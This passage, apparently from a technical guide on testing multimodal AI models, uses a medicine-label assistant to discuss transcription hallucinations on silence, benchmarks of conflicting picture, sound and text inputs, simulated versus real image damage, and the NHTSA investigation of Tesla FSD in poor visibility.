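| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08 | 2.74 | 4.06 | 6.17 |

The "before" columns describe the same model, but its failure rate ranges from 76% to nearly 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the papers counted failures. Wang and colleagues counted any output, Aparin and colleagues counted clips that Whisper's own checks failed to reject, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted the text left after discarding outputs with a high no-speech probability. Because of these differences, only the change within each row is a fair comparison.

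Each method either made transcription of real speech worse or may do so in a way that wasn't tested. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's change made Whisper reject 2.9% of real LibriSpeech recordings as silence. Aparin and colleagues' change raised the character error rate on one Chinese collection from 10.5% to 66.2%. Wang and colleagues' method barely changed LibriSpeech scores, although they trained on non-speech audio alone. But in Zolkepli's experiment, models trained without spoken phrases also kept their LibriSpeech scores while dropping short phrases, and Wang and colleagues didn't test short phrases.

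Methods outside the model need the same care in scoring. Barański and colleagues deleted loops and known invented phrases from the transcripts, which reduced "detected hallucinations" to zero. That result was guaranteed, because they detected hallucinations by looking for the same loops and phrases. The WER is more informative. Deleting the loops and phrases lowered it from 104.8% to 17.1%. Using a speech detector to remove the silent parts first lowered it to 8.0%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 6.5%.

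### A test set for the label assistant

For the label assistant, a tester can combine recordings that should produce no words with recordings that should.

| Recording | Correct transcript | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Room tone from homes, 1 to 35 seconds long | Nothing | Invents a request |
| A fan, a kettle or a barking dog | Nothing | Turns sounds into words |
| "No", "okay" and "thank you", spoken quietly | The words spoken | Deletes short replies |
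| The same replies with room tone before and after | The same words | Loses speech surrounded by silence |
| A question with a ten-second pause in the middle | The question | Fills the pause with invented text |
| "No, no, two tablets" | Every word, once for each time spoken | Deletes repetitions or loops |
| Questions with noise, echo and lost packets | The question | Misses a number, a drug name or "not" |

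The recordings should include older speakers, people with speech impairments and every language the service supports. The tester should run the recordings through the whole app, including any speech detector and its no-speech settings, and save the text at each stage. A general audio model that answers directly should respond to silence with a message that it detected no question.

Testers should report results for silence and speech separately. Suppose the assistant receives 3,000 silent recordings and 20,000 one-word replies a month. One version writes words for 60% of the silent recordings and loses 5% of the replies, which makes 1,800 false transcripts and 1,000 lost replies. A second version writes words for 5% of the silent recordings but loses 20% of the replies, which makes 150 false transcripts and 4,000 lost replies. The second version would score better on a test of silence alone,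 although it fails more often overall.

The safer version depends on what the app does next. If it asks the user to repeat a lost "no", the result is a short delay. If it treats silence as agreement after asking "Have you already taken a tablet today?", losing the "no" could make someone miss a dose. The tester should trace both kinds of error to the answer the user receives.

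## Testing inputs that contradict each other

The label assistant can also receive clear inputs that don't belong together. Suppose a user has a box of 850 mg metformin tablets, but the app attaches an old photograph of a 500 mg box. The photograph and the user's question are both intact, so tests for blur, noise or missing images wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

A wrong input can be worse than a missing one because it can outweigh another input that would have been enough by itself. In the metformin example, the drug's name and the question alone favoured 500 mg by 4 to 1. Suppose the user asks how many of "my 850s" to take, which supplies evidence of 100 to 1 for 850 mg. Without a photograph, the combined odds are 25 to 1 for 850 mg, the correct strength. The photograph of the 500 mg box supplies evidence of 1,000 to 1 for 500 mg, which changes the combined odds to 40 to 1 for the wrong strength.

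### Why removing a channel doesn't measure reliance

It is hard to tell how much a model relies on picture or sound by removing one of them from ordinary videos, because the two carry unequal amounts of information. A clip of a barking dog shows its breed, its colour and the garden around it, while the sound reveals little more than that there is a dog. Muting the clip would only slightly reduce the number of correct answers, even if the model made full use of the sound.

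Picture and sound also usually support the same answer, so a model can answer a question about one from the other. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) asked the model Qwen2.5-Omni to name the sound in short clips. It was right 46.6% of the time with the sound. With silence, it was right 54.4% of the time according to the paper's results table, or 46.6% according to its text. Accuracy did not fall in either case, so the model must have inferred the sounds from the pictures.

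*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) introduces OMD-Bench, a test designed to avoid these problems. It uses 27 objects and events, such as a dog barking or a typewriter, that people can recognise from video, sound or a written passage alone. In a check, people recognised 93 to 95% of them from each channel. The model must identify the object and then recall a fact about it, choosing among the correct answer, three answers that would be right for other objects, and an option to decline.

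The researchers then replaced the content of each channel with that of another object, in every possible combination. Each of the 255 questions has eight versions, and the test has one set with real video and sound and another with AI-generated video and sound, for 4,080 cases.

### Eight versions of one question

The table shows the eight versions of a question about a car, to which the right answer is Germany. The examples of replacement video and sound are invented. The last column gives the average accuracy of ten models on all 255 questions in the AI-generated set when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

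| Video | Sound | Text | Right answer | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | Car | Germany | 90.0 |
| Horse | Car | Car | Germany | 83.9 |
| Car | Rain | Car | Germany | 89.3 |
| Car | Car | Bells | Germany | 70.5 |
| Horse | Rain | Car | Germany | 79.6 |
| Car | Rain | Bells | Germany | 68.7 |
| Horse | Car | Bells | Germany | 36.4 |
| Horse | Rain | Bells | Decline to answer | 52.6 |

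The simplest measure of reliance on a channel is the drop from the first row when only that channel changes. The drop is 19.5 points for text, 6.1 for video and 0.7 for sound. When the text described bells, Gemini 2.5 chose Italy, the answer for bells, even though the video and sound were both of a car.

The other rows show how much each channel matters when another is already wrong. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

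| Channel replaced | Other two correct | Video already wrong | Sound already wrong | Text already wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19.5 | 47.5 | 20.6 | |
| Video | 6.1 | | 9.7 | 34.1 |
| Sound | 0.7 | 4.3 | | 1.8 |

Text mattered most in every comparison. The difference between text and sound was statistically significant for all ten models, and the difference between text and video was significant for six.

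Al Nazi and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average a channel's contribution over all combinations of the others. Sound had a negative value in seven models, and the researchers conclude that sound actively harms those models. But the negative values come mainly from comparing the last two rows, where accuracy is higher with no correct channel (52.6%) than with correct sound alone (36.4%). The right response is to state a fact when only the sound is correct and to decline when no channel is, so a model that declines readily will do better in the last row regardless of how well it processes sound. In the three comparisons where the right answer stays the same, correct sound helps slightly.

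Low reliance on sound may also mean that a model can't recognise the sounds. The recognition rates show only that the channels are equally clear to people. In *AVI-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most of 28 models did worse on tasks led by sound than on tasks led by pictures. The written passages may also give models more information than a short clip does.

Barua and colleagues draw this distinction for text and pictures. A model can follow a passage because the passage supplies stronger evidence, even if the model gives pictures more weight. Research on human perception changed in a similar way. Psychologists first explained conflicts between the senses as one sense dominating another, then found that making vision less reliable could change which sense dominated.

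### Declining too often and too rarely

The table shows how often three of the models declined to answer in the AI-generated set, as percentages. The first row shows how often human reviewers judged declining to be the right response.

| | No channel replaced | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.0, step by step | 3.2 | 5.4 | 24.2 | 50.8 |
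| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

By this standard, models decline too often when two channels are wrong and too rarely when all three are. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.0 answered more often in every condition. Its accuracy on consistent inputs rose from 90% to 96%, but it correctly declined only 51% of the time when everything conflicted, down from 81%. By contrast, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking declined more often when everything conflicted if told to reason step by step, at 69% instead of 61%.

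The first is less clearly an error than the second. With two channels replaced, the model may receive a horse, a car and bells, and nothing in these inputs makes the car the right object. The reviewers probably chose the car because it was usually the only answer option that fitted any of the three inputs. When the researchers removed the options for two Qwen models, accuracy in this condition fell from about 66% to 6%. An assistant that points out that the three inputs are unrelated is behaving sensibly, even if OMD-Bench marks it wrong.

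The benchmark's overall score for declining can also obscure whether a model declines too often or too rarely. The score is the average gap between the model's and the reviewers' rates of declining. Gemini 2.0 and VideoLLaMA2 have similar scores, 21.1 and 22.4 points, but Gemini 2.0 declines too readily when two channels are wrong, while VideoLLaMA2 almost never declines.

The models' confidence was a poor indicator that their inputs conflicted. With two channels replaced, Gemini 2.5 averaged 98.5% confidence but 70.5% accuracy. With all three replaced, average confidence ranged from 68 to 97% across the eight models that supplied probabilities. That range is harder to interpret because it includes confidence in the option to decline, which was nearly always correct. With step-by-step reasoning, six of the eight stayed at or near 100% confidence in every condition. This may be because the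 researchers measured confidence in the final choice, which the written reasoning had often already settled.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

### When picture and sound disagree

Chen and colleagues also built MMA-Bench, a test with 658 clips in which people can see and hear the source of a sound. They made a second copy of each clip and replaced its sound with that of a different clip, so that a video of a church bell might have the sound of a dog barking. For every clip, the model answers one question about what it shows and one about what it sounds like. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

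| Model | Picture question, matching | Picture question, conflicting | Sound question, matching | Sound question, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score on conflicting clips suggests that it answered almost entirely from the picture, even though its 59% on matching clips looked like a moderate ability to hear. Qwen2.5-Omni lost accuracy on both picture and sound questions when the clips conflicted, so each channel interfered with the other. A short caption naming the wrong object reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy even more, to 37.8% on picture questions and 12.0% on sound questions, although the picture and sound still matched.

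Models don't always favor text when inputs conflict. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models a picture, a sound and a sentence that each indicated a different answer. The models followed the picture most often in 18 of 20 combinations of model and input type. The researchers also compared direct evidence, such as a photograph of a cat, with a statement in the same channel, such as a picture of the words "A cat is involved here". When the sound was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the picture in 49.7% of cases if it was a photograph and 12.7% if it showed a written statement. Gemma 4 followed real recordings 0.9% of the time and spoken statements 25.4%. A test that compares photographs with written claims therefore can't separate a model's preference between images and text from its preference between direct evidence and statements.

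### Which channel dominates depends on the task

*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 3,400 questions that require combining channels or resolving a conflict between them. People answered 88.6% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.2% and Qwen3-Omni 44.0%. For one video, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated a voice's false claim that the front of a board had snapped off, although the footage showed the board's nose digging into the sand and its rider flipping forward.

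Across ten open models, the researchers attribute 86 to 95% of failures to one channel dominating. The design of conflict questions partly produces this result, because the misleading channel supplies the obvious wrong answer. The dominant channel changes with the task, which is a more useful finding. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each channel dominated for four of the conflict tasks.

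| What conflicts | Sound | Image | Text or prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voice gives the wrong cause of a visible event | 18 | 4 | 67 |
| The procedure differs from the evidence | 14 | 5 | 64 |
| The background sound doesn't fit the scene | 52 | 6 | 17 |
| A quantity is made up | 41 | 8 | 31 |

The rows don't add up to 100%, even with the small category for failures to combine channels, so only the differences within a row are reliable. "Text" in OMD-Bench is a passage describing an object, but in C3PO it is little more than the question, so dominance by text in C3PO mostly means reliance on the language prior.

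The ten open models answered 61.6% of conflict questions correctly when the recording included a disclaimer, such as a remark that the ruler on screen is only illustrative, and a separate image could settle the disagreement. They answered 5.5% correctly when a confident voice contradicted the video and nothing else helped resolve the conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the higher score to both the disclaimer and the extra image, but a test would have to vary them separately to show which one matters. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have raised the Gemini models' scores.

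### When following the text is right

Text can be an instruction as well as evidence. If a user types "ignore the old label and read the new one", a model that gives the text priority is behaving correctly. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) calls the ability to use the channel the instructions specify "modality following". Blocking 5% of the attention heads responsible for this ability weakened it but left general language and vision skills intact.

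Models also treat instructions differently depending on where they appear. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six models one instruction as typed text and a conflicting one inside a picture. The models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the picture, although they nearly always followed either one when it came alone. This is desirable for many apps, because typed text usually comes from the user, while words in a photograph may just be from a poster in the background.

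A typed note about a medicine is different, because it makes a claim that could be wrong. Test designers must decide what the model should do when the note and the photograph disagree, and the tests above use different rules. OMD-Bench accepts the answer with the most support among the channels, MMA-Bench accepts the answer that matches the named channel, and *Tri-PvP* requires the model to point out the conflict. *CARGO-VL* (2026) describes cases in which both sources agree, only the image is right, only the text is right, or both are wrong. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the truth from a source other than the inputs.

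How the label assistant should respond depends on the question. Suppose the photograph shows a box labelled 850 mg and the user's typed note gives the strength as 500 mg.

| Question | Good response |
|---|---|
| What strength does the box say? | 850 mg |
| What strength did I write down? | 500 mg |
| How many tablets make up my dose? | Says that the box and the note disagree and asks the user to check |
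| My note is out of date. What strength do I have? | 850 mg |

A pharmacist should approve these responses before the test. The tester should first give the model the photograph and the note separately, and set aside cases where it can't read one of them. Each conflict also needs a reversed copy, with 500 mg on the box and 850 mg in the note, because the model's language prior makes 500 mg the likelier answer. The tester should also vary the order of the inputs. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that order can change which input a model follows, and *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) argues that some apparent preference for text may be an effect of position. For each question, the tester should count separately how often the model follows the photograph, follows the note, points out the conflict or gives an unrelated answer.

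### Training on matching and conflicting pairs

Training can teach a model to use the channel the question names. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, took pairs of music clips with different answers to the same question, such as "Is there a cello sound?" They combined each picture with each sound, making two matching and two conflicting combinations. For questions about sound, they labelled each combination with the answer its sound supported.

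The same grid measures how much the picture influences the answer. In this invented example, each number is the logarithm of the model's odds for "yes".

| | Cello sound | No cello sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello in picture | +3 | +1 |
| No cello in picture | −1 | −3 |

Changing the sound moves the score by 2 on average, and changing the picture moves it by 4. The picture's share of the total effect, which Ma and Lin call the Shortcut Index, is 4 / (2 + 4), or 0.67. For a question about sound, the index should be 0. Ma and Lin started from a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with extra training, which had an index of 0.56. Training it on the grids lowered the index to 0.22, a reduction of 59.9%.

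They also compared the grid with simpler kinds of training, updating only a small set of added weights. The table shows, in percent, how the models responded to 510 conflicting pairs from questions held out of training. The last column leaves out replies that the scoring program couldn't interpret.

| Training examples | Followed sound | Followed picture | Couldn't be scored | Followed sound, scored replies only |
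|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 | 43.0 |
| All four pairs | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 | 67.0 |
| Only one of the two conflicting pairs | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 55.1 |
| Conflicting pairs labelled as mismatches | 33.6 | 29.9 | 36.5 | 52.8 |
| One channel removed at random | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 | 51.1 |

Removing a channel at random had less effect because a missing picture supplies no evidence, so it can't contradict the sound. The model never learns to discount a picture that supports the wrong answer, because whenever both channels are present, they agree, and the picture predicts the answer as well as the sound does. In the full grid, each picture appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so only the sound predicts the answer.

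Ma and Lin also tried rewarding the model for good descriptions of its inputs. Three of the four reward designs increased the picture's effect, and the result for the fourth was inconclusive. The grid training carried over to everyday sounds that weren't in the training data. With these sounds, the model followed the sound in 62.5% of conflicting pairs, up from 44.4%.

Chen and colleagues similarly trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 13,277 clips, most of them conflicting. Its accuracy on sound questions about conflicting clips rose from 25.2% to 79.8%. Accuracy on matching clips also rose, from 46.6% to 88.1%, so part of the gain came from learning the task. When the caption was false, the model still answered only 28.6% of sound questions correctly.

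Neither method teaches a model to notice that its inputs conflict. Ma and Lin excluded conflicting pairs when training on questions that need both channels, because those pairs had no known answer. If the label assistant learned only to follow the channel named in the question, it would read the strength from yesterday's photograph without mentioning that the user had asked about a different box.

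## Comparing test results with real cameras and real use

A corruption test measures how a model handles damage made by software. The label assistant will receive photographs from real phones, so the tester also needs to know whether both kinds of damage cause the same failures. A software filter can match the average accuracy drop from real damage but cause errors on different photographs, or make the model ask for help where a real photograph would make it guess. With speech, signs of invented text appeared in 0.01% to 55% of clips, depending on the source of the recordings, and results for images may also vary by source.

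### What a filter leaves out

Most filters add one fault at a time, but a phone photo of a dim bedroom can be blurred, noisy and smeared by noise reduction all at once.

Real noise also depends on the light. The number of photons that reach a sensor cell varies by chance. If a cell collects N photons on average, the standard deviation is √N, so the noise relative to the signal is 1/√N. With 10,000 photons this is 1%. With 64 times less light, the cell collects about 156 photons and the relative noise rises to 8%. Grain is therefore relatively stronger in shadows than in bright areas, whereas the Gaussian noise filter in ImageNet-C uses one strength for the whole picture.

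The camera then processes what the sensor recorded. Each cell measures only one colour, so software estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. It also corrects the colours, brightens dark areas, removes grain and sharpens edges. Real noise goes through all of these steps, but a filter adds noise after them.

### Photographing the same scene twice

*R-Bench*, which sorts 33 corruptions by both step and effect, includes real damaged photographs. Li and colleagues mounted a camera on a wheeled robot and took a clear picture. They then introduced a fault, for example by blocking or shaking the lens, and immediately took a second picture of the same scene. Reviewers discarded pairs that looked too similar. The real photographs cover two steps, the environment and the camera, and software produced the damage for the other five.

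The researchers tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and five people, then excluded the highest and lowest human scores. The table compares people with GPT-4o, the best of the models. Scores are out of 100 and are averaged across multiple-choice questions, short answers and descriptions.

| Step where the damage arises | Source of the damage | GPT-4o | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Real capture | 57.8 | 62.5 | 4.7 |
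| Camera | Real capture | 57.2 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Analogue-to-digital conversion | Software | 61.4 | 67.5 | 6.1 |
| Encoding | Software | 65.6 | 66.3 | 0.7 |
| Transmission | Software | 65.7 | 71.3 | 5.6 |
| Decoding | Software | 62.0 | 70.8 | 8.8 |
| Enhancement | Software | 63.4 | 69.2 | 5.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that real damage harms models far more than damage made by software, and suggest that training data contains more of the software-made kind. But people also did worse on the real captures. Their average was nearly 8 points lower on the two real steps than on the other five, while GPT-4o's was 6 points lower. The robot's scenes or the questions about them may have been harder.

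The same results support the researchers' view more strongly when sorted by visible effect. The largest gap between GPT-4o and people, 9.6 points, was on the "wild" group of scene and camera faults. To settle the question, the researchers could have added software versions of these faults to the robot's clear pictures, so that the scenes and questions were the same for both kinds of damage.

People scored about 67 at all three severity levels, even though Li and colleagues had defined the highest as strong enough to mislead people. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.4 to 60.4 across the same levels.

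The overall gap between people and GPT-4o depends on the kind of question. On multiple-choice questions, people scored 90.9 and GPT-4o 73.5, although the paper's main results imply 77.7 for GPT-4o. On short answers, GPT-4o scored 71.2 and people 67.8. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lead there mainly to open questions on which people's answers varied, so the multiple-choice comparison is more reliable.

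### Darkening the sensor's data

Photographing thousands of scenes twice takes a lot of work, so some researchers simulate the camera more closely instead. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) has about 9,400 questions on 3,911 indoor views rendered from 52 scanned homes. The questions cover rooms, objects, colours and which object is closest.

A stored pixel value isn't proportional to the amount of light, because cameras use more of the available values for dark tones. Park and colleagues approximate the relation by raising the pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 2.2. They darken this result and convert it back:

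new value = (old value^2.2 × 2^(−E))^(1/2.2).

E is the reduction in exposure, measured in stops. Each stop halves the light. The table shows what happens to a white pixel, which normally has a stored value of 255.

| Level | Stops | Light remaining | Stored value of white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 136 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 72 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/64 | 39 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 |
| 5 | 9 | 1/512 | 15 |

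At level 5, every tone from black to white has to fit into 16 values. Brightening the picture later spreads these values out, but it can't separate tones that have already merged.

A second version of each picture adds noise. The software reverses the camera's processing to estimate the raw sensor data. It then adds random variation in photon counts, noise from the electronics, faint horizontal bands and rounding errors, and processes the data back into a picture. Models did worse on these pictures than on pictures that were only darkened.

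Park and colleagues used pairs of normal and low-light photographs from one depth camera, darkening each normal photograph and comparing it with its real low-light partner. Adding sensor noise reduced a measure of the difference between real and simulated noise from 14.8 to 3.3. The pictures as a whole became only slightly more similar, with a standard similarity score rising from 25.4 to 26.1 decibels. This is good evidence that the noise is more realistic, at least for that camera. It isn't evidence that models would fail on the same questions with real photographs, because the researchers didn't compare models' answers on the real and simulated ones.

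The mild levels may also be too noisy. The published procedure simulates photon noise for 100 to 300 times less light, then sets the picture's brightness separately. If it does this at every level, a level 1 picture has much more grain than a real photo of a room with a quarter of the light. Elsewhere, the paper describes the noise as depending on the level, but it doesn't give different settings for each level.

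Accuracy fell for every model as the pictures got darker. At the darkest level, some models scored lower than GPT-4 did without any picture. Scores of 30 to 35% at levels 4 and 5 were close to the 33% expected from guessing.

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which the researchers examined in more detail, mostly missed objects rather than reporting absent ones. At level 5, it failed to report 89% of the objects that were present and falsely reported 5% of those that were absent. It answered "black" to 88% of colour questions, although black was correct for only 15%. A tester who counted only false reports of absent objects would have missed most of this model's errors.

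Running the noisy pictures through programs designed to enhance dark photographs raised accuracy at levels 4 and 5 but lowered it at levels 1 to 3. Accuracy never became as high as it was for well-lit pictures. A tester who tried only very dark photographs might therefore recommend brightening, even though it lowers accuracy on slightly dim ones, which are more common.

Park and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and people open-ended questions about darkened scenes. At level 4, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0 to 66.8, while the human score fell from 85.1 to 50.7. GPT-4o may have used differences in pixel values that are too small to see on a screen, or it may have guessed well from the questions. Asking the questions without the pictures would help separate these explanations. People who check whether a dark photograph is readable should therefore also see a brightened copy. Otherwise, the tester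 may wrongly conclude that the photograph doesn't contain the answer.

### Tying image quality to distance

*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes image quality by the number of pixels that cover one metre of the scene, which is more useful than a label like "high blur" to someone deciding where to install a camera. A standard for surveillance cameras sets minimum values for human viewers: 25 pixels per metre to detect a person, 62.5 to observe, 125 to recognise and 250 to identify.

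For a camera with focal length f and a sensor of height h, the distance at which a picture H pixels tall has p pixels per metre is

D = H × f / (p × h).

The simulated camera has a picture height of 1,080 pixels, a 2.8-millimetre lens and a sensor about 3 millimetres high. At 43.8 pixels per metre, halfway between the first two limits, the distance D is 23 metres, and a person 1.7 metres tall is about 74 pixels tall in the picture. The other two test distances, 10.8 and 5.4 metres, give pixel densities halfway between the next pairs of limits.

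Yee and colleagues rendered people in three outdoor scenes, by day and at night, and simulated a night-vision camera by brightening and cleaning the night pictures. They asked 17 VLMs whether a person was visible and compared the models with YOLO11x, a conventional object detector. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Day, 5.4 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 5.4 m | Night, 23 m | Night vision, 5.4 m | Night vision, 23 m |
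|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95.1 | 53.5 | 62.8 | 47.0 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 60.3 | 79.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.9 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 91.3 | 81.4 |

Simulated night vision helped GPT-4o mini but not Qwen2.5-VL, so brightening had mixed effects here too.

Gemma 3's high scores may come mostly from answering "yes". Every daytime picture seems to contain a visible person, and if so, a model that always says "yes" would score 100% on them. For the night pictures, the researchers also report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases. At 5.4 metres, Gemma 3 had a macro-F1 of 51.3, while a model with the same accuracy that always said "yes" would score 48.1. The test needs daytime pictures of the same scenes without people.

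The night labels are also uncertain. People looked at 2,000 pictures and judged whether the person was visible in each, and a program extended their judgements to the rest. In a check, the program was right about 90% of the time.

All the pictures are rendered, so the distances at which models fail still need checking with a real camera. Measuring size in pixels is also useful for other tasks. For the label assistant, a tester can photograph a ruler beside a box and count the pixels per millimetre. At 5 pixels per millimetre, digits 3 millimetres tall are 15 pixels tall in the photograph. If the tester knows what size in pixels is readable, they can then work out how far away users can take the photograph.

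### Mixing real and edited scenes

RoboStressBench tests models on difficult scenes for robots. Wu and colleagues took 2,927 of its 7,183 examples from existing collections, made 2,596 by editing pictures with AI, and gathered 1,660 from the internet and their own cameras. Annotators checked that each edit showed the intended difficulty and that the question and answer still fitted the picture.

Comparing results on the edited pictures with results on their easier originals can show how much accuracy a particular change removes. Pictures that were difficult from the start have no easier original, but they contain combinations that an editor might not think of. Wu and colleagues accept that edited pictures can't fully replace natural ones.

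After editing, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5 models, but only from 10.0% to 9.9% for InternVL3.5 models, which answered few questions correctly even before editing.

The overall scores reflect more than how well models handle damage. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the best score at 58.1%, and GPT-5.5 scored 46.2%. Many tasks require the model to draw a box around an object, and a box counts toward the overall score only if its overlap with the correct box is at least 95% of the area the two cover together. Only 15% of GPT-5.5's boxes met this threshold, but 80% met a 50% threshold. It usually found the object, even in difficult scenes, but didn't mark its edges precisely. The researchers also limited answers to 64 tokens, which may have held back models that reason before answering.

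None of these four tests compares a model's answers on real and simulated damage to the same scenes. They help testers choose realistic conditions but don't show how well simulated damage predicts real failures.

### Medical scans

A filter applied to a finished medical image can produce the wrong kind of fault. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures coarse and fine wave patterns over several minutes, and software combines them into an image. If the patient moves partway through, the software combines patterns measured in different positions. The image then often contains faint repeated copies of the body's edges, known as ghosts, which an ordinary motion-blur filter doesn't reproduce.

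A tester can simulate this more accurately by converting a clear scan back into wave patterns, replacing some with those from a shifted copy, and rebuilding the image. Metal implants cause a similar problem in computed tomography (CT), which builds an image from X-rays taken at many angles. The metal corrupts some of the measurements, and the reconstruction spreads the error across the image as streaks.

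Real pairs are harder to obtain for medical scans than for medicine boxes. Repeating a CT scan only to test a model would expose the patient to more radiation. But hospitals sometimes repeat an MRI scan because the patient moved, so their archives may contain a spoiled scan and a clear one from the same visit. The tester should have radiologists read the spoiled scan without seeing the clear one, because it isn't fair to expect a model to make a diagnosis from the spoiled scan if the evidence is visible only on the clear one.

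### Driving in glare, fog and dust

Evidence from real use can also come from accidents. On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. FSD processes a continuous stream of camera images and plans a path for the car, so its failure rates can't be applied to a chat model that answers questions about photographs. But both kinds of system need to detect when their input has become too poor to use. A chat model can then prompt the user for another photograph, but FSD has to respond while the car is moving, and at 100 kilometres an hour a car covers 28 metres every second.

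The investigation began with four crashes. In one, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, and the other three involved Model 3 cars, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view is degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed other crashes in similar conditions where Full Self-Driving (FSD) lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

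On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more crashes that may be related, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

The analysis was still open in July, when the regulator sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The regulator asked how far away FSD can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), gives 12 August as the deadline for Tesla's reply. It also says the regulator is reviewing a 2024 change that turned the warning from red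 to yellow and removed its sound.

Crash records can provide evidence about causes by showing when the view deteriorated, whether the system was tracking the vehicle ahead, and when it warned the driver. A warning one second before impact, for example, leaves almost no time to react. The records alone can't prove that a clear view would have prevented the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes, but this is an estimate of what would have happened under different conditions.

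The nine crashes can't show how often FSD fails in poor visibility. They all happened in poor visibility because investigators selected them for it. Calculating a rate requires knowing how far FSD drove in such conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not for mileage in glare or fog separately from mileage in clear conditions. To judge whether FSD makes driving in glare more dangerous, it would also need comparable figures for people driving without FSD.

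The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Complaints about the label assistant would have similar gaps. Ten reports of misread labels would prove that the failure occurs, but users who never notice a wrong strength won't report it.

### Checking a filter against real photographs

A tester can check a filter with a small set of real pairs, for example to see whether results with a darkness filter predict how the label assistant handles photographs taken in a dim bedroom.

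1. Choose about 100 boxes, including uncommon strengths. Keep the framing the same for every photograph of a box.
2. Take two clear photographs of each box, then dim the light and take a third. Let the phone choose its exposure and processing as it would for a user. The second clear photograph shows how many answers change simply because someone took the picture again.
3. Make the artificial copy from the first clear photograph. Put a grey card beside each box, and adjust the filter until the card's brightness and grain match those in the real dim photograph. Don't adjust the filter to match the model's accuracy, because that is what the test compares.
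4. Have people read the dim and artificial versions without seeing the clear ones. Set aside boxes they can't read in either version, and use them to test whether the assistant asks for another photograph.
5. Send all four versions through the whole app with the same question. Save the files that reach the model.
6. Compare the answers box by box, and record whether each failure was a wrong strength or a request for another photograph.
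7. Repeat the comparison with another phone and another model. If the filter ranks the models differently from the real photographs, don't use it to choose between them.
8. Check a random sample of real requests to find out how often such dim photographs occur. The paired set can't show this, because the tester chose the conditions.

Suppose people can read all 100 boxes in every version, and the assistant reads 90 correctly in the first clear photograph. The table shows invented results for those 90.

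| | Artificial copy: correct | Artificial copy: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Real dim photograph: correct | 60 | 3 |
| Real dim photograph: failed | 15 | 12 |

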